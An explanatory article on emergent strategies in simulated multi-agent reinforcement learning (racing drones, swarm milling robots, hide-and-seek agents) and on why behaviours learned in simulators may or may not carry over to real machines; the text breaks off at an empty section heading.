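# Emergent behaviour in simulated reinforcement learning, and what carries over to real machines

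## Simulators, learned behaviour and the gap to real machines

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Roboticists use it to train drones, walking robots and robot arms, usually in a simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. Training sometimes produces strategies that nobody programmed, which researchers call emergent behaviour. In simulation, drones have learned to block a rival on a race track, hide-and-seek players have learned to shut out their pursuers with boxes, and prey have learned to flock. But a simulator only approximates the world, so a strategy that works there may fail on a machine with real motors, real air around it and a draining battery.

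### How a drone learns from reward

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues from the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind trained a 220-gram racing drone in simulation to fly a 75-metre circuit of seven gates against other drones.

Fifty times a second, the drone receives an observation, which is a list of numbers giving its own position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next two gates, and the relative position and velocity of each rival. With three rivals, the list has 57 entries. A neural network turns the list into an action, here four numbers that set the total thrust and the rates of turn about three axes. A conventional controller on board then works out the motor speeds. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions.

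After each action the simulator computes a reward, one number for that fiftieth of a second. Geles and colleagues built it from four terms:

$$\text{reward} = \text{progress} - \text{rotation} - \text{proximity} + \text{rank}$$

The progress term gives one point for every metre the drone moves closer to the next gate, so a drone heading straight for a gate at 20 metres per second receives 0.4 per step. The next term subtracts a little for fast rotation. The proximity term applies when the nearest rival is less than 20 centimetres away, and it rises steeply from about 0.001 at that distance to more than 1 at 10 centimetres, which counts as a collision. The rank term gives the leader of a four-drone race 0.01 per step and the last drone 0.0025, a difference equal to the reward for three-quarters of a centimetre of progress. A crash usually ends the flight and subtracts at least one more point.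 This reward is dense, meaning that the drone receives it continuously, whereas a sparse reward would come only at events such as passing a gate first.

A drone that chases progress now may hit a gate half a second later, so training maximises a sum over time:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many flights, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Zurich team set $\gamma$ to 0.985. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for 47% of an immediate one, and a reward three seconds away for about 10%.

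Training starts from a network with random parameters. The network flies in the simulator, and the learning algorithm identifies the actions that led to a higher sum of rewards than a second network had predicted. It then adjusts the parameters to make those actions more likely. This cycle ran 5,500 times, and no one specified a manoeuvre at any point.

### When the rivals learn too

When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, and its updates change how well their policies perform (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2024). For example, a rival that is learning alongside a drone changes its behaviour during training, unlike a gate, which stays in place.

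Suppose drone A learns to overtake on the inside of a bend because drone B leaves room there, and B then learns to close the inside line. A's policy, the track and the air haven't changed, but the same move from the same position now ends in a crash. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) call this non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that it removes the mathematical guarantees that standard single-agent algorithms will settle on a solution. The effect is stronger when agents know less about one another's policies, according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026).

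The best racing policy therefore depends on the opponents. Because those opponents keep changing as they learn, each agent has a reason to find counter-moves, which is why researchers looking for emergent strategies are drawn to multi-agent training. It also makes the learned policies fragile. When Geles and colleagues trained four drones together, the drones settled on complementary racing lines and almost never collided. But much of what they had learned was specific to one another's habits, and when each raced copies of itself, race completion (the share of the course flown before a crash) fell to about 60%.

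### Three meanings of "emergent"

People who call a behaviour emergent can mean that no reward term specifies it, that nobody expected it, or that it exists in the group but not in any single member. Using one word for all three obscures how often a behaviour fits one meaning but not another.

Where "emergent" stands alone here, it means that the reward does not name the behaviour. This is the easiest sense to check, because anyone can read the reward formula. The Zurich drones' blocking of passes qualifies because no term mentions it, although the rank term rewards it indirectly. Geles and colleagues also present proactive collision avoidance as something the agents evolved, but that is harder to accept, since the proximity term and the crash penalty both encourage it directly. Even the anticipation is less surprising than it sounds, because a policy that maximises the sum of rewards over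 the next few seconds has to avoid crashes before they happen.

Surprise depends on the observer. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère made it part of a test for emergence. A designer describes the local interactions in one language, and an observer describes the global behaviour in another. The behaviour is emergent if the link between the two is not obvious to an observer who knows the design. Luc Steels had built a robot with one program for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls, and he called its wall-following emergent because neither program represented an equal distance to the wall. Ronald and colleagues disagreed because anyone who knows the two programs can work out what the robot will do. A behaviour can also stop passing the test as people become familiar with it. They wrote that computer flocking passed in 1987 but arguably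 no longer did once animators were using it widely. A researcher who wants to claim surprise would do well to write down her expectations beforehand.

Surprise also covers plain mistakes. Karl Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, shows outtakes in which simulated animals came upon unforeseen ways of cheating.

For the group sense, Altmann and colleagues offer a formula. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a yes-or-no test of behaviour, such as "finishes without a collision". A property is emergent when

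$$\mathcal{F}(\pi_1 \otimes \cdots \otimes \pi_N) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \cdots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N),$$

that is, when the verdict on all the policies running together differs from the verdict one would reach by testing each alone and requiring all to pass. Drones that Geles and colleagues trained without rivals are a clean case. Each can fly the course by itself, but four copies in one simulated race choose the same line and collide at the first gate 85% of the time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws the same boundary from the other side: it keeps the emergence of agency in a collective apart from skills that individual agents pick up in company, such as the tool use in hide-and-seek.

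Flocking can be emergent in some senses of the word and not in others. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), simulated prey were rewarded only for staying uncaught. One animal learned at a time, and after each episode the researchers copied its policy to all the others. The prey learned to flock, with alignment and cohesion close to those of Boids, the hand-written flocking program of 1987. The behaviour is emergent in two senses, because no part of the reward was for flocking and a single animal cannot flock. But it was hardly unexpected, since a crowd could distract the predator and the researchers had a flocking program ready for comparison. They were surprised that the learning algorithms never found a simpler strategy, turning away from the predator, which would have earned more reward. The prey may therefore have flocked as much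 because of the algorithms' limits as because of any advantage of flocking.

### Why the learning happens in simulation

The Zurich policy took 200 million interactions to train, in about 27 hours on one graphics card. Each interaction lasts a fiftieth of a second, so the same experience on hardware would take 1,111 hours (46 days) of uninterrupted flight with three rivals in the air. Training was about 41 times faster than real time because the simulator ran 144 races at once. Each race advanced at less than a third of real speed, counting the pauses to update the network. The 27 hours don't include training the fixed pool of opponents, which the team had prepared beforehand.

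Cost and safety are also reasons to train in simulation. Early in training, a policy acts almost at random, and a collision that loses a point or two in a simulator can destroy a real drone. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), adds that real experiments need human attendants and are difficult to automate.

Simulated experiments are also repeatable. Geles and colleagues sampled 1,000 line-ups of opponents and ran each one 64 times from a grid of starting positions, which no one could do with drones in real air.

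Finally, a simulator gives researchers access to every variable, including contacts and forces that no sensor on the machine measures, and they can base rewards on them. They can also start a flight at speed in the middle of the track, or make the rivals invisible and intangible until the learner can fly, as the Zurich team did. But Aljalbout and colleagues say that rewards based on such privileged data, and restarts that no real robot could perform, are some of the causes of trouble on hardware.

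### The sim-to-real gap and its sources

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and how it behaves on hardware. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define it for a policy $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi),$$

where $\psi$ is any measure of performance, applied identically in both places. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap, take its absolute value, and distinguish it from the reality gap, the mismatch between the two worlds themselves. The distinction matters in practice. Nobody can remove the reality gap, but a policy that tolerates the mismatch may still perform equally well on both sides. In four-drone races the Zurich policy completed about 90% of the course in simulation and 90.87% in flight, with no further training on the hardware (zero-shot transfer).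 By that measure the gap was close to zero, though the real figure rests on three races.

The mismatch has many sources, including errors in the simulated dynamics, the way bodies move under forces. Simulators commonly treat a frame as perfectly rigid when a real one bends and vibrates, and they reduce contact between surfaces to a few points with a simple law of friction. The values for mass, drag and friction may be wrong. Time advances in steps, and small errors from each step accumulate. Batteries are easy to overlook. Their voltage sags under load, which reduces the available torque, so the machine falls short on manoeuvres at the limit of its power. Developers seldom model this because the sag depends on the battery's temperature, age and recent use.

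Simulating the motors also introduces errors. In many simulators, motors deliver the requested torque instantly, whereas real motors lag and have dead zones, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter or cap commands in ways the user cannot see. The motors on the Zurich drone have a time constant of 33 milliseconds, so they take that long to cover about 63% of a requested change in speed. The policy sends a new command every 20 milliseconds, before the motors have finished responding to the last one. Geles and colleagues included this lag in their simulator because a policy trained without it could learn turns that the hardware cannot follow.

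Simulators usually model sensor error by adding random error of a fixed size to perfect measurements. Real errors vary with motion, temperature and light, and successive errors resemble one another. Simulated cameras also often omit lens flare and rolling-shutter distortion. The Zurich drones avoided most of these problems because a motion capture system of 42 external cameras supplied the position and velocity of every drone, so their results hold for a hall with that equipment.

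Delay causes larger errors the faster a machine moves. Da and colleagues note that most simulators apply an action the moment the policy issues it. On hardware, measurement, computation and transmission take time, and some messages are lost. The Zurich team trained with random delays of up to 40 milliseconds. Its drones reached 22 metres per second, and at that speed a drone travels 88 centimetres in 40 milliseconds, more than half the width of a gate.

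Among the sources of the gap between simulation and reality, other agents matter most for strategies such as blocking. Aljalbout and colleagues discuss this problem for people, whom simulators usually replace with figures that follow preset paths and react in simple ways. A policy can learn to exploit reactions that no person would have. The same reasoning applies to robots. If a drone's simulated rivals always give way, it never has to learn how to respond to one that holds its line. Downwash from a rival's propellers also pushes on any drone beneath it, an effect that a simulator written for a single drone doesn't need to model.

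### From evolved creatures to deep reinforcement learning

In 1994 Sims published virtual creatures made of rigid blocks and driven by networks of simple computing elements. He bred them by mutating and recombining those that swam, walked or jumped best, or that won control of a cube from an opponent. The creatures existed only in simulation. Evolutionary robotics, which developed in the same years, applied this kind of selection to controllers for real robots, although the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs which worked well in simulation would almost certainly fail outside it. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, using the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They built a simulator from measurements of its sensors and motors, and evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and seeking light in thirty runs, with no noise, the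 measured amount of noise or twice that amount. They then ran the controllers on the robot. With the measured amount of noise, its behaviour matched the simulation very well, although the researchers graded the match by eye and conceded that so small and precise a robot is probably far easier to simulate than most. Reinforcement learning became known for its results in games, first backgammon and later, with deep (many-layered) neural networks, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips then helped to bring deep reinforcement learning to walking machines, robot hands and drones that have beaten human champions.

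## Deciding what the simulator must model

Whoever writes a simulator limits the strategies that agents can discover in it. If the program lets two agents occupy the same place, neither can block the other, however long they train and whatever the reward. Leaving something out can also let agents learn strategies that fail on real machines. For example, a manoeuvre that looks safe in the program may bring down a real drone.

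Each effect added to the simulator uses computing time and introduces parameters that somebody has to measure. Some researchers have argued for modelling as little as possible, and their approach has produced working robots.

### From grid cells to disturbed air

In a grid world, agents move from cell to cell. They can learn to divide up territory, take turns or close in on a target from two sides. They can block one another only if the rules forbid two agents from sharing a cell; otherwise they pass through each other. Under that rule, an agent standing in a corridor one cell wide stops every agent behind it, at no risk to itself, because agents in a grid world can't crash.

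A two-dimensional particle world has continuous positions and velocities instead of cells, so an agent needs time to reach a place and more time to stop. A pursuer can head for where its prey will be, and the prey can turn sharply to make the pursuer overshoot. Flocking and circling also become possible, since they depend on distances and headings. But the world has no corners to hide behind and nothing to pick up, and particles can't pass over or under each other.

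Rigid-body simulators add shape, mass, contact and friction, usually in three dimensions. The hide-and-seek agents that used boxes to shut out their pursuers needed this level of detail, because a box can serve as a wall only if it has volume and stays where an agent pushes it. Contact is difficult to compute accurately, and agents sometimes learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers that all push in the same direction relative to its frame, so it has to tilt before it can move sideways. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of quadrotors in a simulator that models each one as a rigid body, with motors that respond with a lag and drag that grows with speed. They describe no force from one drone's airflow on the other. The drones still learned to block and overtake, though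 neither is specified in the reward, and the researchers saw a block on real drones too. So a study of blocking can probably leave out aerodynamic interaction between drones, at least for 32-gram drones flying in pairs.

Geles and colleagues in Zurich used the most detailed simulator considered here, in which each drone also disturbs the air around the others. A drone can then learn to stay out of a rival's wake. This level of detail also removes strategies, such as flying half a metre beneath a rival, which works well only if the simulator leaves out the air that the rival pushes down.

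### The quadrotor equations

The Zurich simulator describes each drone by 17 numbers: three for position $p$, four for attitude $q$, three for velocity $v$, three for the body rates $\omega$ (how fast the drone is turning about its own axes) and four for the propeller speeds $\Omega$. Five equations give their rates of change, which a dot denotes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot{p} &= v \\
\dot{q} &= q \cdot \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \omega/2 \end{bmatrix} \\
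\dot{v} &= \frac{1}{m}\, q \odot \left(f_{\text{prop}} + f_{\text{aero}}\right) + g \\
\dot{\omega} &= J^{-1}\left(\tau_{\text{prop}} + \tau_{\text{aero}} - \omega \times J\omega\right) \\
\dot{\Omega} &= \frac{1}{k_{\text{mot}}}\left(\Omega_{\text{ss}} - \Omega\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line gives the rate of change of position, which is velocity. The second gives the rate of change of attitude. It looks odd because $q$ is a quaternion, a set of four numbers that encodes an orientation and, unlike three angles, stays unambiguous when the drone points straight up or down.

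The third line is Newton's second law. The propeller force $f_{\text{prop}}$ and the drag $f_{\text{aero}}$ are expressed in the drone's frame, so $\odot$ rotates them into the room's frame. Dividing by the mass $m$ gives an acceleration, and $g$ adds gravity. Propeller force grows approximately with the square of propeller speed, and the Zurich team used measured data to correct this simple law.

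The fourth line is the equivalent law for rotation. The torques $\tau$ come from the air and from differences in thrust between the propellers. $J$ is the inertia, or resistance to being turned, about each axis. The term $\omega \times J\omega$ is the gyroscopic effect that makes a spinning body wobble when its axes have different inertias.

The last line models the motor lag. The propeller's speed approaches $\Omega_{\text{ss}}$, the speed at which it would settle, at a rate set by $k_{\text{mot}}$, the motors' 33-millisecond time constant.

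The equations, read from bottom to top, show why blocking works on a quadrotor. To move aside, a drone must change its propeller speeds, which produces a torque. The torque starts a rotation, the rotation tilts the thrust, and only then does the drone's velocity begin to change. Even if the drone could point its full 14 newtons of thrust sideways at once, moving over by one metre would take 0.18 seconds, and at 20 metres per second it would cover 3.5 metres in that time. A drone that close behind a rival can't move aside in time, though it could in a grid world.

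### Air from the other drones

For the air beneath each propeller, Geles and colleagues start from momentum theory, an idealised account of how a propeller produces lift. A propeller that sweeps out an area $A$ draws air through at speed $v$, so a mass of $\rho A v$ passes every second, where $\rho$ is the density of air. In the ideal case the air is moving at $2v$ further down. The thrust $T$ equals the momentum given to the air each second, which is $2\rho A v^2$, and therefore

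$$v = \sqrt{\frac{T}{2\rho A}}.$$

A hovering drone of 220 grams needs 2.16 newtons of thrust, or 0.54 from each of its four propellers. These belong to the 3-inch class and measure 7.37 centimetres across, so each sweeps 0.00427 square metres. With air at 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre,

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{0.54}{2 \times 1.225 \times 0.00427}} \approx 7.2 \text{ metres per second.}$$

That is a moderate breeze blowing straight down. At full thrust the figure rises to about 18 metres per second.

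The formula gives the air's speed only at the propeller. To track the air beyond it, the simulator releases 96 particles in a cone beneath every rotor at each step, and their velocities spread and fade as they would in a turbulent jet. When another drone comes near, the simulator estimates the local wind from the particles around it and uses the drone's speed relative to that wind in $f_{\text{aero}}$. The researchers call the airflow model "only a very coarse approximation". It could not be made exact, because turbulence is among the chaotic phenomena that, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, even a perfect model could not reproduce.

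Geles and colleagues tested whether their coarse downwash model changed what a drone learned. They had two drones fly circles of 3 metres' radius, one half a metre above the other. The upper drone could not observe the lower one, which started either 0.1 or 0.5 seconds behind it. For this test they changed the reward to penalise any departure from 2.5 metres per second. They flew each configuration 15 times. Without downwash in training, the lower drone stayed near or behind the upper one, and its altitude varied from one condition to the next. With downwash in training, it sped up despite the penalty, overtook the upper drone and held its altitude. Training with and without an effect requires an extra training run, but it directly tests whether a behaviour depends on that effect.

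### Modelling only what the behaviour needs

A simulator can always include another effect. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) argued that it has to be accurate only about what a controller (the evolved counterpart of a policy) uses to do its task.

Jakobi divided the contents of a simulator into two parts. The base set consists of the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour needs, such as how the wheels respond to a motor signal. Everything else, which Jakobi called implementation aspects, is there only so that the simulation can run, and doesn't have to resemble anything real. A controller should transfer to hardware if it relies only on the base set and tolerates the errors in it.

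Jakobi varied the simulator at random from one trial to the next to force controllers to meet both conditions. He varied the implementation aspects so widely that any controller depending on them would score badly, and varied the base set a little, roughly by the size of the error the modeller suspected in it. Varying physical parameters during training later became common as domain randomisation.

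In the first experiment, a Khepera robot drove up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. Jakobi's simulator modelled only straight, endless corridors. When the robot had gone far enough along the first, the program rotated it by 90 degrees and placed it in a second, facing the wall. The only inaccuracy was the wall behind the robot, which in a real maze has an opening where the stem comes in. The simulator therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random, so that a successful controller had to ignore them. The whole simulator took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers.

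Evolution took about four hours on a workstation of the time and simulated what would have been 17 months of continuous driving. On the real robot, the controller turned correctly in all 60 trials. Twenty of those trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than the simulated corridors, which ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres.

The Khepera is an easy robot to simulate, so the second experiment is the better test. It used a camera robot at the University of Sussex that hung from rails and had a warped mirror, loose drive belts and motors that often jammed. The robot had to steer towards a triangle and away from a square under disco lights. The simulator set a brightness range for each surface and varied everything about how the values within that range arose. The robot succeeded in 195 of 200 trials, and one of the five failures happened when Jakobi's body blocked the lights.

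With too much randomisation, no controller succeeds even in simulation. Jakobi ran into this problem with the triangle task and had to abandon the network design and evolutionary method from an earlier study because they failed run after run.

A more serious drawback for emergent behaviour, which Jakobi acknowledged, is that evolution in a minimal simulator can't use anything the modeller hasn't thought of. Jakobi could list what the robot needed because the behaviour wanted in the maze was already known, but someone who trains drones to see what they will come up with has no such list. If the strategy involves other agents, their reactions also belong in the base set and may well be the hardest thing to model.

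### Making the simulated robot worse than the real one

Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2025), at George Mason University, also used a very simple simulator in *Simulate Less, Expect More*. They made the simulated robot worse than the real one in every respect they could, so that success in simulation might be enough to guarantee success in reality. Researchers usually simulate an ideal robot instead, then try to build one that is nearly as good.

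The test case was milling, in which a group of robots arranges itself into a rotating circle. Each robot drives forward at a constant speed and has one sensor, which detects only whether another robot is in front of it. It steers left if it detects one and right otherwise. The robots don't communicate, and the rule doesn't specify a circle.

The researchers began by measuring their Flockbots, two-wheeled robots 15 centimetres across. Three of the robots, told to drive at 25 millimetres per second, reached only 86% to 89% of that speed. The infrared sensor reported a robot that wasn't there 5 to 8% of the time. They then built a simulator in which speeds varied more from robot to robot than they had measured, and in which the sensor's detection region was simpler and more limited than the real one.

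They state the requirement formally as

$$T\big(\mathcal{R}(x_i(0), t)\big) \subset \mathcal{R}(z_i(0), t).$$

Here $x_i$ is the full state of real robot $i$, and $z_i$ is the simulated state, which has only a position and a heading. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of states the robot could reach within time $t$ from its starting point. $T$ discards whatever the simulator doesn't track from the real state. In words, the simulated robot must be able to go wherever the real one could. If a real robot sometimes veers five degrees off course, the simulated robots must sometimes veer at least that far.

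The next step was to run the simulator at many combinations of speed and turning rate and mark on a chart what the group did at each. Vega and colleagues call this a phase diagram, after the charts that show whether water is ice, liquid or steam at a given temperature and pressure. With nine robots, theirs had four regions:

- dispersion, where the robots spread out towards the walls;
- stable milling;
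- semi-stable milling, where the group turns about a centre but its members keep colliding;
- unstable collisions that bring the robots to a halt.

The researchers assigned the regions by eye. They also started the simulated robots close together and facing outwards, because robots scattered at random often never met.

Nine real Flockbots, set to the middle of the stable region (0.15 metres per second and 0.75 radians per second), milled the first time they all ran together. At those settings, a robot that sees no others drives in a circle with a radius of 20 centimetres, which is too small for nine robots of that width to form a ring. The robots must therefore be responding to one another to mill, not just each driving in its own circle.

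Five of nine tests with real robots, run at different settings, matched the diagram. In the other four, the real robots milled more easily than the simulated ones. *Indirect Swarm Control* (2023) describes a related check with four to eleven Flockbots, in which the diagram predicted that well-shaped circles would need nine robots, and the experiments matched this prediction.

### Does success in a harsher simulator carry over?

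Vega and colleagues write $B_s(E)$ for the probability that the behaviour appears in simulation under conditions $E$, and $B_r(E)$ for the probability that it appears in reality. They hope that

$$B_r(E) \geq B_s(E),$$

and they say "hope" themselves. The nine tests are consistent with it, but nobody has proved it, and it doesn't follow from the condition on reachable sets.

That condition requires the real robots' paths to be among those the simulator can produce. If the group milled on every such path, the real robots would mill too. But a simulator only samples the possible paths, and if the group mills in 95% of runs, the real robots could still behave as in the other 5% every time. For example, the simulator covers the possibility that a wheel always pulls to the left, but its random variation may seldom produce a group in which most of the wheels do so.

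It is also unclear what "worse" means for a group. Vega and colleagues point out that differences between individuals can be useful. Individual bumblebees start fanning the nest at different temperatures, which keeps the nest's temperature stable. If variety among robots helps them to mill, a simulator that exaggerates the variety makes milling easier than it is in reality.

Noise can help a single robot too, as Jakobi and colleagues found in their 1995 experiments with the Khepera. One light-seeking controller, evolved with twice the measured noise, was close to optimal in simulation but useless on the robot. It used two light sensors, one on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were too dimly lit to give the network a positive input. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally raised both readings at once, and the robot moved forward.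 The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

This was the worst case of the thirty, but the averages show the same pattern. The researchers scored the match between simulation and reality out of ten. Light-seeking averaged 5.6 with no noise, 7.8 with the measured amount and 5.4 with double that amount. Obstacle avoidance averaged 6.2, 8.0 and 6.8. These differences are only suggestive, because each group had five controllers and the researchers scored them by eye. The light-seeker is stronger evidence because the researchers could trace how it worked.

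Jakobi's later explanation was that the extra noise had been present in every trial, so controllers could evolve to depend on it. The remedy was to vary the noise level between trials. This matters more for learned policies than for the Flockbots, whose fixed rule could not adapt to the simulator. A training algorithm keeps any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits noise meant to make the task harder.

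A harsher simulator is also a poor guide to what won't work. Before the Flockbots, Vega and colleagues tried floating robots and a small ground robot called SMARS. Neither produced milling in simulation, and the team concluded that it could never have worked on them. But a behaviour that fails in a harsher simulator may still work on real robots, because success in simulation is sufficient but not necessary. The Flockbots milled at four settings where their simulated versions could not. Giving up on the two earlier robots may have been a sensible use of time, but the simulations didn't show that they were incapable of milling. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) makes a more modest case for simple simulators, as a way to choose which physical experiments to run.

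The same research group later saw a prediction fail in the other direction. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2025) measured milling instead of judging it by eye. They counted a group as milling if its robots kept moving at the set speed and the farthest robot from the centre was less than 1% farther out than the nearest. They ran ten simulations for each point on the diagram and then tried the settings on wheeled robots with cameras. Six robots milled, as predicted. With seven, the simulator predicted a stable circle, but the real one formed and then gradually broke apart. The simulated robots in this study had ideal motion and sensing, so the result doesn't refute the idea of exaggerating robots' flaws in simulation, but it does show that a setting that works can be very close to one that doesn't.

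The same robots ran a second behaviour, in which each robot backs away when it sees another and otherwise turns on the spot. The aim is for the group to spread out evenly, and it did so in every trial, although the simulator was no more detailed than the one that had failed for seven milling robots. A robot that backs away too late or too far can correct itself the next time it sees a neighbour, whereas a milling circle only holds if every robot keeps its place.

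## Training agents so that strategies are not written in advance

Agents can find only the strategies that their simulator makes possible. Which of these they find depends on how they train, especially on which opponents they face.

### Opponents as a source of tasks

A designer could teach a drone to overtake by having it practise passing a stationary drone, then a slow one, then one that defends its line. But she would then have written much of the strategy herself. Competition can produce such a series of exercises without her. When one side finds a way to win, the other side faces a new problem, and its solution becomes a problem for the first side. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, a sequence of tasks that the agents create for one another.

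The opponents are usually about as good as the learner, which helps it learn. A beginner that plays an expert loses every game whatever it does, and it can't learn from a reward that never varies.

The sequence doesn't necessarily lead to better play, though. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors, so countering each move in turn leads back to the start. Much of the work on competitive training aims to prevent such cycles.

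### Self-play, past versions and leagues

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. The method has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that training can also go in cycles, with agents forgetting how to beat their earlier versions.

Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. Its next version learns to play paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. Each new version beats the previous one in every game, yet the fourth is no better than the first. In game theory, all four are exploitable because each loses heavily to the opponent best suited to beat it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) points out that any policy that always makes the same move in this game is maximally exploitable.

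The usual training statistics don't show whether self-play is working, because an agent and its copy each win about half their games whether they are improving or cycling through the same strategies. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) studied two agents in a deliberately minimal game and found that they overfitted to their current opponent without any sign of it in the self-play win rate. Researchers therefore need to test their agents periodically against opponents not used in training.

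Fictitious play, a method from 1951, is a remedy for the cycles. Each new policy is the best response to the average of all earlier policies, not just to the latest. After one round of rock and one of paper, the best response is paper again, because it beats rock and ties itself. Scissors becomes the better choice only once paper makes up a larger share of the history. The player still switches between choices, but the three shares each approach one third, a mixture no opponent can exploit. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of the average always falls to zero in the long run. But finding the best response in each round with deep reinforcement learning means solving an entire learning problem.

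Fictitious self-play is a practical way to train an agent against its earlier versions. Researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and pick opponents from them at random. If the agent forgets how to beat an old strategy, it loses games to the checkpoints that use it. However, it spends much of its time beating early versions that could barely play.

Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses opponents by how well the agent does against them. If $w_i$ is the share of games that it wins against saved opponent $i$, the rule in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* gives the chance of meeting that opponent next as

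$$p_i = \frac{f(w_i)}{\sum_j f(w_j)}.$$

The sum runs over all the saved opponents, and the researcher chooses the function $f$. Suppose the agent beats three past opponents in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. With $f(x) = (1-x)^2$, it meets them in 1%, 23% and 76% of its games, so it mostly practises against the one that usually beats it. With $f(x) = x(1-x)$, the shares are 21%, 58% and 21%, so it plays the evenly matched opponent most often. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that opponents far too strong for the learner waste as much training as those far too weak, which is a reason to choose the second function.

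An agent's past versions can only confront it with strategies that it has already tried. If none of them ever attacked early, the current version has never had to survive an early attack. DeepMind's answer was league training, which it used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The league had three types of agent, which *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes:

- The main agent trains against a pool of past opponents, with priorities as above. It is the one that the researchers want to keep.
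- A main exploiter trains only against the current main agent and looks for any strategy that beats it, however poor that strategy would be against others. It then joins the pool, so the main agent has to correct the weakness.
- A league exploiter looks for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the extra agents in its training league greatly increased the computation required. Some of the league's strategies came from people, because its agents began as networks trained to imitate human games. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in other agents, to that starting point to keep the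 league diverse, according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021).

In Zurich, Geles and colleagues trained racing drones with a smaller league. They drew opponents from the drone's own checkpoints 75% of the time, saving a new one every 100 iterations until there were about 55. Otherwise they drew from 20 fixed policies. Four of these had trained alone for lap time and flew aggressively, as if the track were empty. The other sixteen were snapshots of four drones that had trained together. The fixed policies gave the learner opponents that flew differently from it. But unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, none was trained to expose the learner's weaknesses, so a drone from such a league may still have a weakness that no opponent has exposed.

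### Hide-and-seek at OpenAI

The best-known autocurriculum comes from hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker, Ingmar Kanitscheider and five colleagues at OpenAI had one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a rigid-body simulator. Each game had two ramps and three to nine boxes, some of them elongated, and the walls and rooms varied from game to game. An agent could move, grab a nearby object and drag it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Instead of images, agents received the positions, speeds and sizes of whatever was in front of them and in their line of sight.

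Each game, or episode, lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers couldn't move and nobody received a reward. After that, each hider received +1 at every step when all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Any agent that strayed too far from the play area received a penalty of 10. The reward had no terms for boxes, ramps or locks.

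The agents began with random networks and trained by self-play. At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make shelters. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and climb over it. The hiders countered within about 10 million more by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

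That defence worked until about 380 million episodes, when the seekers began climbing a locked ramp to get onto a box and riding the box to the shelter, a trick that relied on a quirk of the simulated physics. As the runs approached 500 million episodes, the hiders learned to lock every box before the seekers could move. The strategies appeared in the same order in three training runs with different seeds.

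The researchers could not have identified these stages from the reward alone. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because a team of one or two didn't have time to lock them all. The researchers identified the strategies by watching games and tracking how far agents moved the objects.

### What the researchers changed

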